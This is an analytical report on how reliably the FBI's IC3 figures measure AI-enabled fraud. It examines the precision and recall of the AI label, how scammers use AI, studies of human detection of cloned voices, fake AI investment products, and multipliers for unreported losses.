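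| Cloning a customer's voice to get into a bank account | Nothing, because the bank hears the voice | Only if the bank tells the customer |
| Cloning a relative's voice | A call from someone the victim knows | Often, once the relative turns out to be safe |
| Faking a video of a public figure to promote an investment | An advertisement or clip | Often, but perhaps only after losing money |
| Faking a live video call with an executive or official | A moving face and a voice | Sometimes, from a delay or odd lip movements |
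| Making pornographic images of the victim | A picture the victim never posed for | Almost always |

Victims have the best chance of recognizing AI when it imitates someone they can contact. The father in the earlier example could telephone his daughter, so he did not need to notice anything wrong with her cloned voice. The widow had no such way to check, because she had never met the man who seemed to be sending her love messages.

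According to the FBI, AI tools can also correct mistakes in text that might otherwise be signs of fraud. The FBI adds in its 2025 report that investment scammers can quickly generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient. Each victim sees only one conversation, so they cannot see the scale that would suggest AI was involved. Likewise, someone a scammer picked with the help of software would see the scammer's approach but not how the scammer picked them.

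Spotting a fake also doesn't prove that AI produced it. The FBI points out that people have manipulated video and audio for decades. Without AI, a romance scammer can use stolen photographs of a real person, and a caller can imitate an upset teenager.

The 2024 warning asks victims to tell IC3 who contacted them, how they paid and what happened. Although the whole warning is about AI, it does not specifically ask victims to say whether they suspect AI was used. Neither does the FBI's July 2026 warning about AI-generated videos of a senior FBI leader directing people to a fake IC3 website. In that warning, the FBI advises readers to look for distorted hands, unrealistic faces and delays in the voice, but acknowledges that AI-generated content is "often difficult to identify".

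### What scammers use

The most direct evidence comes from people who worked in scam compounds. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance-baiting, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders in Southeast Asia's scam industry between 2022 and 2025. Romance-baiting scammers build a friendship or romance over weeks of messages, then steer the victim to a fake cryptocurrency platform. Of the insiders interviewed, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 were managers, money launderers, AI specialists and others in higher positions.

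The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in rough drafts and asked for a better tone, translated messages into the victim's language, and gave the model a chat history to draft the next reply. Gressel and colleagues classify both these language tools and short "verification" video calls with a swapped face as routine, meaning that at least 75 percent of the 34 described them, although video calls were rare in the scams.

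Fewer than 35 percent of the 34 described early experiments toward full automation, such as having one worker use AI to answer several victims at once. Insiders explained that trafficked workers still cost less than automated access to a model. Senior staff took over to extract large sums. A typical victim in 2025 was therefore probably talking to a person who used AI, not to a chatbot acting alone.

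The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to the industry these interviews cover, criminal organizations in Southeast Asia that use forced labor. These scams account for most of the losses from investment fraud. If language tools are as common across the industry as they were among the 34 insiders, AI wrote, polished or translated at least some of the text that most of these victims read. Recall for investment fraud would then be near the bottom of the range in the earlier table.

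That assumption is doubtful, because the researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, not by random sampling, and several may have worked in the same compound. A worker who uses ChatGPT every day may also write to some victims without it. The study supports the claim that AI is common in these operations, but it can't show what percentage of complaints involve AI.

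AI use seems patchier among less organized criminals. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied discussions on cybercrime forums, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from over 15 years. It found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption of established criminal businesses. AI had made the most difference in work that was already heavily automated, such as running social media bots and manipulating search results, and in some romance scams.

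Most forum talk about voice cloning and deepfake video in social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or information) concerned news stories, and discussion of deepfakes in commercial fraud was largely speculative. Among the exceptions was a member who sold sexual content under a false identity and described using a cloned voice to answer customers in real time and, in a few cases, appearing on a deepfake video call. Hughes and colleagues caution that their data give little direct insight into consumer and corporate fraud, where they think AI use is mostly confined to more professional operations. Their results therefore do not contradict the interviews from the compounds, but they are a good reason not to assume that every online scammer uses AI.

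Email data come closer to a measurement. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) describes a study in which researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks estimated that AI had generated 51 percent of spam and 14 percent of business email compromise messages in April 2025. They studied malicious emails that Barracuda had detected, and calibrated their software on emails sent before ChatGPT existed, which people had almost certainly written.

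The lead author, Wei Hao, said that attackers mainly used AI to remove typing and grammar mistakes, not to change their tactics. The scam workers described something similar, and recipients are least likely to notice this kind of use. Even the researchers could not be sure whether AI had written a particular email. They could estimate the share of emails written by AI only because they had a very large collection and older emails for comparison, while a victim usually has a handful of messages.

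How much AI-enabled fraud the FBI's count misses also depends on what qualifies as using AI. A scammer who asks a chatbot to fix one sentence has used AI, but the scam would probably have gone ahead without it. If every such case counted, the FBI's label would capture only a very small share of AI-enabled fraud, but that wouldn't show that AI caused much of the loss.

### Can people recognize AI?

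Several research teams have tested whether people can recognize cloned voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. They played single clips to 300 listeners, who judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. Half the clips were real, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Listeners correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices, which means they accepted about four in ten clones as real.

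Another 304 listeners in the same study heard two clips and judged whether both were the same person. The researchers did not tell them that some voices were AI-generated. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. They rarely judged two different people to be the same, even though the researchers had chosen similar voices.

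Clones did less well in a larger test. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners about recordings of 100 public figures. When listeners compared a real recording with a clone of the same speaker, they said the two were different people 41 percent of the time. They also said this 31 percent of the time when both recordings were real and came from the same speaker, so the clones raised the figure by only about 10 percentage points. Listeners did not identify the speaker by name in more than three quarters of all trials, so the results mostly concern unfamiliar voices.

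In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 participants 16 clips based on scripts from fraudulent calls about banking, taxes, lotteries and prizes. Half the clips were AI-generated. Participants classified only 37.5 percent correctly, while guessing would average 50 percent, and many were fairly confident in their wrong answers. The experiment had too few participants and voices (two human and two artificial) to show that people in general do worse than chance. Human speakers who happened to sound stiff could alone have pushed the score below half, and most participants did label five of the eight human recordings as AI.

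People's accuracy at detecting voice deepfakes varied widely in earlier studies. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 studies in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* and found that many reported accuracy between 60 and 80 percent. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners in one large experiment identified deepfakes about 73 percent of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

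Barrington and colleagues summarize earlier experiments in which people did no better than chance at telling AI-generated portraits from photographs. Accuracy for video ranged from slightly above chance to at least 80 percent for fabricated political speeches, where viewers often know the speaker well. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that puts human accuracy in detecting deepfakes at about 55.5 percent overall.

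Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment with text, the medium that matters most for romance and investment scams. For seven days, 22 volunteers each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were people. One partner was a program built on two commercial language models. It split up its messages, added small typing errors, waited before replying and went offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

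The volunteers reported more trust in the program than in the human partner, and 46 percent complied with the program's request, compared with 18 percent for the human's. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers, and the two partners recommended different apps, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether AI is better than people at fraud. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Still, the experiment suggests that people can talk with a chatbot every day for a week without coming to distrust it. It did not test the more common situation in the compounds, where a human scammer edits or translates messages with AI. This use of AI should be harder to recognize, since a person still decides what to send and can answer unexpected questions.

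### From the laboratory to a complaint

Listeners in an experiment have some advantages over victims. In most of these tests, participants know that some of the voices are artificial, and their only task is to identify them. Someone who answers a call from what sounds like a crying grandchild has no such warning and may have to decide within minutes whether to send money. Phone audio may also hide flaws that a listener could hear in a clean recording.

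Gohsen and colleagues tried to make the task more realistic by having 30 participants do a simple memory exercise while listening to newsreaders' real and cloned voices. The exercise did not generally reduce accuracy, and watching related news footage improved it. But neither condition is much like fear for a relative, so the study does not establish how well people judge a voice in an emergency.

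Victims have other advantages. They can ask questions, and the conversation may last much longer than the clips in the study by Barrington and colleagues, which averaged about five seconds. Listeners in that study did better with longer clips. A victim may also know the real person's voice extremely well, but the evidence on familiar voices is limited. In one study in the review by Gohsen and colleagues, participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognized it as fake only 37 percent of the time. They could choose among five answers, including "no idea", so the score is not directly comparable with the usual 50 percent for guessing. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), a study of how people judge the personality of cloned voices, notes that effects may differ for family members and close friends.

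The most important difference is that experiments measure what people can tell while they listen, whereas victims write their complaints after discovering the fraud. By then the father has spoken to his daughter, and an investor may have read that the celebrity in the video never endorsed the company. A bank or the police may also have told the victim how the scam works. So a person can be completely fooled by a clone during the call and still report the next morning that the scammers used AI.

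The 60.8 percent accuracy of Barrington and colleagues' listeners therefore does not imply a recall of 60.8 percent. For cloned voices of relatives, the share of victims who mention AI could be higher, because the impersonation comes to light afterwards. Hindsight is less useful for an AI-written message, because the victim learns that the man in the chat was a criminal but still has no reason to think about what software he used.

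Some victims do not realize they are being defrauded. SecureWorld reports that the FBI's Operation Level Up, which looks for victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, notified 3,780 people in 2025, and that 78 percent of them had not known they were being scammed. Victims who did not recognize the scam are unlikely to have noticed that the scammer used AI, for example to translate messages with ChatGPT.

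### What the count probably catches and misses

IC3's count is most likely to include cases in which AI recognizably impersonated someone or produced an image the victim knew was fake. Examples are a relative's cloned voice, a celebrity's deepfake endorsement and a fabricated sexual picture of the complainant. The count is likely to miss most cases in which AI only helped with writing, translation or choosing targets. It probably also misses synthetic profile pictures and documents, unless they contain an obvious flaw.

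The FBI's breakdown by crime type is consistent with this. Investment complaints, where fake celebrity videos are a known tactic, have the AI label far more often than complaints of phishing or business email compromise. The difference could also mean that email criminals rarely use AI, but that explanation is less convincing for business email compromise, where AI generated an estimated 14 percent of the messages.

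That estimate gives only a hypothetical figure for recall. If scammers had used AI-written emails in 14 percent of the 24,768 business email compromise complaints, there would have been about 3,470 such cases. IC3 labeled 135, so its recall would have been about 4 percent.

The calculation is a useful illustration but not an estimate. Barracuda counted attacks that its software had detected, many of which probably never cost anyone money or led to a complaint. AI-written emails might make up a larger or smaller share of the attacks that succeed. The 14 percent also comes from a single month, and some of the 135 labeled complaints may concern cloned voices instead of emails.

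None of these studies supports an estimate of the share of AI-enabled fraud complaints that received the label, either overall or for any one crime type. The interviews and the email study support the FBI's broader claim that its count misses AI-enabled fraud, particularly where AI was used for text. They do not show that AI played a part in most of the $8.0 billion in investment losses without the label, or how much smaller those losses would have been if AI had not been used.

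## When does a mention of AI overstate AI's role?

A complaint can also mention AI when the offender used none. Scammers may advertise an AI product that does not exist, and victims may wrongly suspect that AI was used. Other complaints are about an AI company or mention AI only in passing. Labeling these complaints as AI-related fits IC3's definition, but it makes the label a less precise measure of offenders' use of AI. No one appears to have measured how common such complaints are, and no one outside IC3 seems to have audited the label.

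### AI as bait

A clear example is a case that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates U.S. investment markets, filed in May 2026. The SEC (2026) alleges that Nathan Fuller, a Texas resident, raised about $12.3 million from some 150 investors, partly by promising to trade cryptocurrency with AI-based bots. He allegedly told some of them to expect returns of more than 40 to 50 percent within 30 to 45 days. According to the SEC, the bots did not work as he described. He allegedly spent at least $6.2 million on himself and used about $5.5 million for Ponzi-like payments, which leaves at most about $0.6 million for trading of any kind.

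An investor who reported this scheme to IC3 would probably mention the bots, which would qualify the complaint for the AI label. The AI incident monitor hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also includes the Fuller case. Its entry, *SEC Charges Texas Man for $12.3M Crypto Fraud* (2026), classifies the case as one that "explicitly involves AI systems" because of the alleged bots.

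Some schemes combine false claims about AI with real use of it. The SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) concerns four supposed investment clubs and three fake cryptocurrency platforms that allegedly took at least $14 million from US investors between January 2024 and January 2025. No trading took place on the platforms, according to the SEC. Each club was a WhatsApp group in which a "professor" and an "assistant" recommended trades, which they falsely said were based on AI-generated "signals". But some of the clubs' advertisements did use AI, in deepfake videos of well-known financial professionals.

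A victim who reported one of these deepfakes would be describing AI the scammers had used, while someone who reported only the signals would be describing AI that did not exist. The second complaint might still count as correctly labeled because the same scheme used deepfakes, though the victim would not have noticed them.

Victims of these clubs could also mention AI without meaning to. Two of the clubs were named AI Wealth Inc. and AI Investment Education Foundation Ltd., so a keyword search of every field could match the suspect's name. One of the fake investments was a token from "NeuralNet", a nonexistent company that supposedly combined AI with neuroscience and robotics.

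In a group of cases called Operation AI Comply, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against several companies that claimed to use AI to help people earn money from online shops. In one case, the FTC alleges that customers paid almost $2,000 for training in building an "AI-powered Ecommerce Empire", or tens of thousands of dollars for a ready-made shop, and did not make the promised profits.

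A seller may also offer a real AI product but lie about how much money it can make for buyers. The FTC (2025) accused Air AI of misrepresenting its services, their profitability and its refund guarantees. The company agreed to a ban on marketing business opportunities, according to the National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). A dissatisfied customer who named the company in a complaint would mention AI simply by giving its name.

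Scammers who sell a fake AI product may still have used AI in the scam. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2025), which regulates markets in futures and similar contracts, warns that criminals use generative AI to make fake images, voices and live video chats, as well as websites that look like real trading platforms. Scammers selling a trading bot that doesn't exist could therefore have used AI to build the website that advertised it, and their victims would probably never know.

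### Wrong suspicions and passing mentions

In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners mistook about a third of the real voices for AI. If cloned voices are rare, errors at that rate would produce far more wrong suspicions than correct ones. Suppose scammers make 1,000 calls, 50 of them with a cloned voice, and the people who answer are as accurate as those listeners. They would suspect AI in about 30 of the cloned-voice calls and about 310 of the others, so only about 9 percent of their suspicions would be right.

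The real figure is probably higher, because most people who answer a scam call are not listening for fakes. But training may not help much, since participants with phishing education in the study by Bhatti and colleagues misclassified an average of 9.6 of 16 clips. Software might not correct the wrong suspicions either. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* cites research in which people recognized real recordings more reliably than several detection programs did.

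Learning about a scam afterwards can help victims recognize that it used AI, but it can also mislead them. A grandfather who paid a crying impostor might later read about voice cloning and decide that the caller had cloned a voice, when it may have been someone who acted well over a poor connection.

Some people complain to the government about AI products themselves. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes roughly 200 complaints about major AI companies in a database that the FTC runs for law enforcement. Some people objected to usage limits, poor customer service or offensive chatbot answers, and some had confused a cryptocurrency service with Elon Musk's company xAI. Gizmodo obtained 93 FTC complaints about ChatGPT, some from people who had trouble canceling a subscription.

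These complaints went to the FTC, and IC3 may receive few like them, but its categories could include them. The "Other" category, which the FBI defines as criminal or civil matters outside its crime types, has 504 AI-related complaints. Non-delivery fraud can include services of lower quality than the customer paid for. Someone who believes an AI company copied their work could file under copyright. Most complaints about a subscription would add little to the losses, but someone filing a copyright complaint could claim millions.

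A complaint can mention AI without giving any evidence about the tools the scammer used. A victim might write that ChatGPT had warned her about the website, that the scammer had offered her shares in an AI company, or that a chatbot helped her write the complaint. A keyword search would find all three mentions.

### Why investment complaints matter most

The use of AI as bait is likely to distort the losses most in investment fraud, which accounts for 71 percent of them. AI is also an obvious selling point for an investment because it gives the scammer a reason to promise unusually high returns. A blackmailer or a fake tech support agent has less need for a selling point.

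If all of Fuller's investors had filed complaints in 2025 that mentioned the bots, they could have added $12.3 million to the AI-related losses, almost as much as the whole employment row. If a quarter of the AI-related investment losses came from complaints about nonexistent AI products, that would be $158 million, nearly as much as the AI-related losses in the 25 other crime types combined.

Investment complaints may have the AI label more often than any other type partly because scammers use fake AI products as bait and partly because they use fake celebrity videos. The FBI's chapter on AI does not discuss fake AI products, and its tables do not separate the two explanations. To tell them apart, someone would have to read a sample of the 4,356 complaints, starting with the largest losses, and record what each victim wrote about AI.

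### Use and cause

Even when a scammer used AI, the AI may not have caused the loss. AI caused a loss if the victim would have lost less without it. IC3 does not try to estimate how much less, and counts the whole adjusted loss of every marked complaint.

IC3 would record a $40,000 loss for the woman who watched a deepfake video, whether AI caused all, none or part of it. AI caused the entire loss if she would never have visited the trading site without the video, and none of it if an ordinary advertisement with a forged quotation would have convinced her just as well. If she would have sent $10,000 without the video, AI caused $30,000 of the loss.

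Romance and investment scams can succeed without AI. Workers told Gressel and colleagues that they copied and pasted from prepared scripts, and one had heard that a replica trading site cost a little over $200. According to the study, language models became the main tool for writing text in scam compounds only in 2024. People aged 60 or over reported $1.24 billion in investment fraud losses to IC3 the year before.

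AI may still make these scams more effective. In the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, about ten of the 22 volunteers complied with the chatbot's request and about four with the human partner's. At face value, AI was responsible for six of the chatbot's ten successes, because four people would have complied anyway. AI's contribution would be smaller if experienced scammers could have persuaded more than four, which they might have.

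Comparing individual conversations leaves out how many people a scammer can reach. If AI lets a scammer write to twice as many people, some victims will receive a message that nobody would otherwise have sent them. AI would be a cause of their losses even if a human could have written the message just as persuasively.

Judging AI's role also requires looking at the stages of a scam before the money changed hands, because a person who joined only because of a deepfake would have lost nothing without it. In the SEC's case against the investment clubs, most of the losses came from fake token offerings and advance fees, long after investors had seen the advertisements.

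When a scammer sells a fake AI product, the victim may lose money because they believe in AI, even though the scammer uses none. For example, someone might send money because an AI trading bot sounds profitable. These cases matter for warning the public, but they are not evidence that AI tools have made criminals more capable.

### Correcting the count

If precision and recall were known, a short formula would correct the number of complaints for both kinds of error. Let C be the number of complaints with the AI label. C × precision is then the number of correct labels. Recall is that number divided by N, the number of received complaints in which the offender used AI. Rearranging gives:

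N = C × precision ÷ recall

The following table applies the formula to the FBI's 22,364 complaints. The rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Precision | Recall | Correct labels | Wrong labels | AI cases without the label | All complaints in which the offender used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 17,891 | 4,473 | 4,473 | 22,364 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11,182 | 11,182 | 100,638 | 111,820 |
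| 0.4 | 0.8 | 8,946 | 13,418 | 2,236 | 11,182 |

If precision and recall are both 0.8, the published count is right even though a fifth of the labels are wrong, because there are as many missed cases as wrong labels. The count is too high when precision is lower than recall, and too low when it is higher. Finding thousands of wrong labels or thousands of missed cases would therefore not by itself show whether the total is too high or too low.

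Precision and recall both depend on what counts as using AI. If correcting one sentence with a chatbot counts, precision rises, because many people selling trading bots that don't exist have probably done that, but recall falls. A narrower definition, such as impersonating someone with a cloned voice or a deepfake, would probably lower precision and raise recall. The formula works only if both rates use the same definition.

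Losses need their own precision and recall, measured in dollars instead of complaints. Suppose IC3 marks ten complaints. In nine, the offender used AI and the victim lost $1,000. The tenth is about a $191,000 loss to a fake AI trading bot. IC3 also misses one AI-enabled fraud with a $1,000 loss. Precision and recall for complaints are both 0.9, so the count of ten is correct. But only $9,000 of the $200,000 in marked losses involved AI, a precision of 0.045. Recall for losses is 0.9, so the formula gives $10,000, one twentieth of the published $200,000.

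Estimating the losses that AI caused would also require knowing what share of the money victims would not have lost without AI. If half of the FBI's $893 million was actually lost to offenders who used AI (a precision of 0.5), and that half was a tenth of all such losses (a recall of 0.1), the total lost to offenders who used AI would be about $4.47 billion. If AI caused a tenth of those losses, it would have caused about $447 million. The FBI's figure would then be about a fifth of the losses to offenders who used AI, but twice the losses that AI caused.

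### Is the figure a floor?

Several accounts of the FBI's report call the $893 million a minimum. SecureWorld argues that the count reflects only the AI that victims recognized and reported, and Shadow AI Watch concludes that the true figure must be higher because the FBI counts AI only when victims "recognise and describe it". Both assume that victims who mention AI have recognized its use. But Fuller's investors could have described the AI bots in detail without recognizing any AI that he used.

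Malwarebytes' *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-powered scams, FBI says* (2026) makes a different argument, that the reported losses may be the "tip of the iceberg". This is about unreported fraud, not about whether the FBI's figure is too low for the complaints it received.

For those complaints, the count is a floor if offenders used AI in at least 22,364 of the million, or 2.2 percent. This is equivalent to recall being no higher than precision. The loss figure is a floor if complaints in which offenders used AI account for at least $893 million, or 4.3 percent of total losses. In both cases, the complaints in which offenders used AI need not be the ones IC3 marked.

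If any use of AI counts, the evidence on missed AI use makes it likely that both conditions hold. Victims reported losing about $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud. If scammers who used AI took at least about an eighth of that money, the FBI's figure for AI-related losses is a minimum, even if no other criminals used AI. The scam workers interviewed by Gressel and colleagues were not a random sample, but AI use would have to be far less common than they described for the share to fall below an eighth.

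Some complaints were almost certainly wrongly marked as AI-related, so the marked total is not a confirmed minimum, although SecureWorld describes the $30 million in business email losses as having a "confirmed AI component". IC3 probably misses more AI-related cases than it wrongly includes, so the total is probably too low.

The claim that the published figures are a minimum is much less certain if AI use is defined narrowly. Victims often notice deepfakes and cloned voices once they discover the fraud, so recall may be fairly high for these cases. Complaints based on fake trading bots or mistaken suspicions would all count as errors. Precision could then be lower than recall, which would make the published figures too high.

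The evidence also doesn't establish that AI caused at least $893 million in losses. Even if every investment scammer in the FBI's data used AI, losses from investment fraud alone would reach that amount only if AI caused about 10 percent of the $8.6 billion total, and no one has measured the share it caused.

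## Can the figure be scaled up for fraud that nobody reported?

The $893 million includes only losses reported to IC3, and most fraud victims never file a complaint there. The July 2026 update of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) puts the true figure at $6.3 billion. The federation, an advocacy group, multiplied the FBI's total by 7.1 because a government survey had found that 14 percent of fraud victims went to the police. But victims who lose more money are more likely to report the fraud, and data from the same survey suggest a multiplier of about two for losses. Neither multiplier corrects for victims who filed without mentioning AI or who mentioned AI when it wasn't involved.

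### Why victims do not file

Some victims do not report fraud because they are ashamed. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) describes a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings to a scammer and was too ashamed to tell most of his family. Others believe nothing can be done or do not know where to report, according to the first edition of the federation's report, from March 2026. Some do not yet know they are victims. Most of the people the FBI notified through Operation Level Up had not known until then.

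Many victims tell someone about the fraud but don't tell the FBI. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) describes a survey in which the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical agency, questioned about 51,200 adults. Of those who had lost money to fraud in the previous year, 42 percent had contacted a company's customer service and 31 percent had contacted a bank or other payment provider. Only 14 percent had told the police, and 10 percent had told a federal consumer agency.

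A report to one agency may never reach another. The FTC's database received more than 2.6 million fraud reports in 2024, according to the FTC (2025), but the agency referred only about 700 to IC3 that year. It refers only reports of large losses that meet certain criteria, and only if the consumer agrees.

Estimates of the reporting rate vary widely, partly because they cover different victims and reports to different authorities. The March edition of the Consumer Federation of America's report cites all of the following estimates except the combined 4.8 percent, which comes from the FTC.

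| Estimate | Victims | Reported to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Adults who lost money to an online scam or attack | Law enforcement | 26% |
| Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2017 | Adults who lost money to fraud, online or offline | Police | 14% |
| Head of IC3, 2018 | Cybercrime victims | IC3 | 10–12% |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2025 | Scam victims | Law enforcement | About 10% |
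| Analysis of FTC surveys, 2005–2017 | Victims of mass-market fraud | A government body or a Better Business Bureau | 4.8% |

Only the 10 to 12 percent figure is about IC3 itself, and it comes from an official's remark to The New York Times rather than a survey. The figures from the two most recent surveys differ by a factor of more than two. In the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's survey, another 9 to 12 percent of victims said they had told a consumer protection authority or a national reporting site, which could include IC3.

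### The case for multiplying by 7.1

If 14 percent of victims report, there are about seven victims for every one who reports, because 1 ÷ 0.14 is about 7.1. The federation applies the same ratio to losses, which turns $893 million in AI-related losses into $6.3 billion and IC3's total of $20.877 billion into $148.2 billion. The $6.3 billion is part of the $148.2 billion, although beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes AI-enabled fraud as having "added another" $6.3 billion.

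The federation says in the March edition that it chose the survey because it was large and nationally representative, and because it measured reporting to law enforcement, which seemed a good match for an FBI complaint center. Several other sources give lower reporting rates, which would produce larger totals, so the federation calls its method conservative and its result a floor. In the July update, it notes that reporting rates of 4 to 5 percent would imply multipliers of 20 to 25.

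The federation also acknowledges that the method's main weakness is that it treats the share of victims who report fraud as the share of dollars reported. People with larger losses may report more often, but the federation knew of no established national estimate of the difference, so it used 14 percent for both.

For support, it compares its results with other estimates. Australia's consumer regulator, for example, puts total scam losses at about eight times what people report to its Scamwatch service. This is some of the best evidence for a large multiplier because it compares dollars with dollars. However, the regulator's total includes losses that people reported to banks and payment platforms, so some of the losses missing from Scamwatch's figures were recorded elsewhere. Scamwatch is also a separate service from IC3, in another country.

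The 14 percent reporting rate is not as conservative as the federation suggests. Pew's 26 percent is more recent and specific to online crime, and it would give a multiplier of 3.8 and AI-related losses of $3.4 billion. The federation argues that Pew's rate may be too high for fraud victims in general because Pew counted only people who had lost money, but the Bureau of Justice Statistics did the same for its 14 percent.

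### Victims are not dollars

The 2017 survey includes an estimate of how much of the lost money victims reported. According to Morgan, victims who told the police lost an average of $3,440, while those who did not tell them lost an average of $700.

For example, if seven victims had these average losses, the one who told the police would have lost $3,440 and the six who did not would have lost $700 each. Together they would have lost $7,640, which is 2.2 times the reported amount. Multiplying the reported $3,440 by seven would give $24,080, more than three times what they lost.

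The survey's totals lead to the same result. Victims who went to the police lost $1.46 billion of the $3.25 billion lost overall, or 45 percent. Dividing the FBI's $893 million by 0.45 gives about $2.0 billion, less than a third of the federation's estimate.

A rough calculation from the survey's standard errors gives this smaller multiplier a 95 percent range of about 1.6 to 3.7, which would put AI-related losses between $1.4 billion and $3.3 billion. The 14 percent figure also has a margin of error, but the multipliers it gives, about 5.8 to 9.3, do not overlap with the range for the dollar-based multiplier.

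The survey is also a poor guide to very large losses. Its median victim lost $200, while the average loss in the FBI's AI-related complaints is almost $40,000. The bureau also capped the largest amounts in its data to protect respondents' privacy. The total depends far more on whether people who lose hundreds of thousands of dollars usually report it than on what people do after losing $200, and the survey included too few victims with losses that large to show how often they report.

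### What the survey counted

The bureau asked about seven types of fraud against individuals, excluding identity theft, and counted only cases in which the victim lost money and did not get it back. IC3's AI-related complaints are much broader, and include reports of harassment, extortion and data breaches, as well as reports from people who lost nothing, like the father in the earlier example.

These differences affect the complaint count more than the losses, most of which come from fraud. Still, the federation's method scales up the $30.3 million in losses from AI-related business email compromise to about $215 million, based on a survey that did not cover businesses.

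Reporting to the police is also not the same as filing with IC3. The survey had a separate category for federal consumer agencies, which Morgan says include IC3 and the FTC. Only 10.2 percent of victims had contacted any of these agencies, so the share who filed with IC3 was probably even lower. For this reason, 7.1 may be too small a multiplier for the number of victims. But the survey also covered offline fraud, which IC3 does not collect complaints about, so the rate among people who could have filed with IC3 may have been higher.

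A reporting rate from 2017 may not apply to 2025. For example, the rate can rise if reporting becomes easier. The FTC cites research by two economists who found that making the agency's own reporting website easier to use substantially increased the number of reports. Pew's higher rate might mean that more victims now go to the police, but Pew asked only about online crime, so comparing the two surveys can't show whether the rate has risen.

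Like IC3, the survey missed victims who had not discovered the fraud. Someone who still believes in a fake investment will not tell an interviewer that they were defrauded. Neither the 14 percent nor the 45 percent figure accounts for these people, so including them would raise the estimate.

### Different frauds have different rates

The 14 percent is an average of very different rates. Two thirds of the victims in the survey had paid for products or services, such as clothes that never arrived, and 10 percent of them told the police. The rate was 37 percent among victims of what the bureau calls relationship and trust fraud, which includes romance scams and callers who pretend to be relatives.

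For relationship fraud, the multiplier for victims would therefore be 2.7, not 7.1. The multiplier for dollars would be only 1.4, because the victims who told the police had lost 71 percent of the money. Multiplying the $19.0 million in AI-related romance losses by 7.1 gives $135 million, while multiplying by 1.4 gives about $27 million. Both relationship-fraud multipliers are uncertain because the survey included few victims of this fraud.

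Morgan gives no reporting rate for investment fraud, which accounts for 71 percent of AI-related losses, because the survey found ten or fewer cases. About $4.5 billion of the federation's $6.3 billion therefore depends on the assumption that investment fraud victims report at a rate measured mostly among shoppers.

The number of victims also suggests that the survey does not fit investment fraud. If IC3's 72,984 investment complaints in 2025 represented 14 percent of victims, there would have been about 520,000 victims that year, compared with the survey's estimate of about 36,000 for 2017. Investment fraud has grown since then, and an estimate based on so few cases could be far off, but either explanation for the gap is a reason not to use the survey for this crime.

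### How the FTC treats large losses

The FTC estimates unreported fraud as a range, not a single figure. People aged 60 or over reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, and the agency estimates that they actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). The estimate covers all fraud, not just fraud involving AI.

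The range is so wide because nobody knows how often people report large losses. The FTC acknowledges that underreporting is "not well understood", particularly for high losses (quoted in Novak, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, 2026). These losses make up most of the total, with the 6 percent of the older victims who reported losing $100,000 or more accounting for 70 percent of the group's reported losses (Inland News Today, *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025*, 2026).

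The FTC explained its method in the previous year's report, which also gives a range for all ages. It relied on a study that compared customer records from nine of its cases with its complaint database. On average, 2.0 percent of customers had complained in cases where the typical loss was under $1,000, and 6.7 percent in cases where it was higher. The FTC applied these rates to the losses people reported in 2024. For its low estimate, it assumed instead that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had reported the loss. The estimates in the first two rows below are the same under both assumptions, and those in the first three are calculated from the FTC's figures.

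| Size of loss | Reported in 2024 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.15 billion | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to under $10,000 | $0.79 billion | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion | About $176 billion |
| Total | $12.8 billion | $31.3 billion | $195.9 billion |

Both assumptions are probably wrong. Some people who lose $10,000 or more don't report it, and the FTC calls the low figure "very conservative". But the high estimate assumes that someone who lost $500,000 is no more likely to report it than someone who lost $2,000, and none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more.

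Multipliers of 20 to 25 are also based on small losses. The 4.8 percent reporting rate comes from surveys of mass-market fraud, and the median loss in the 2017 survey was $100. That makes the rate a poor basis for scaling up complaints with an average loss of almost $40,000.

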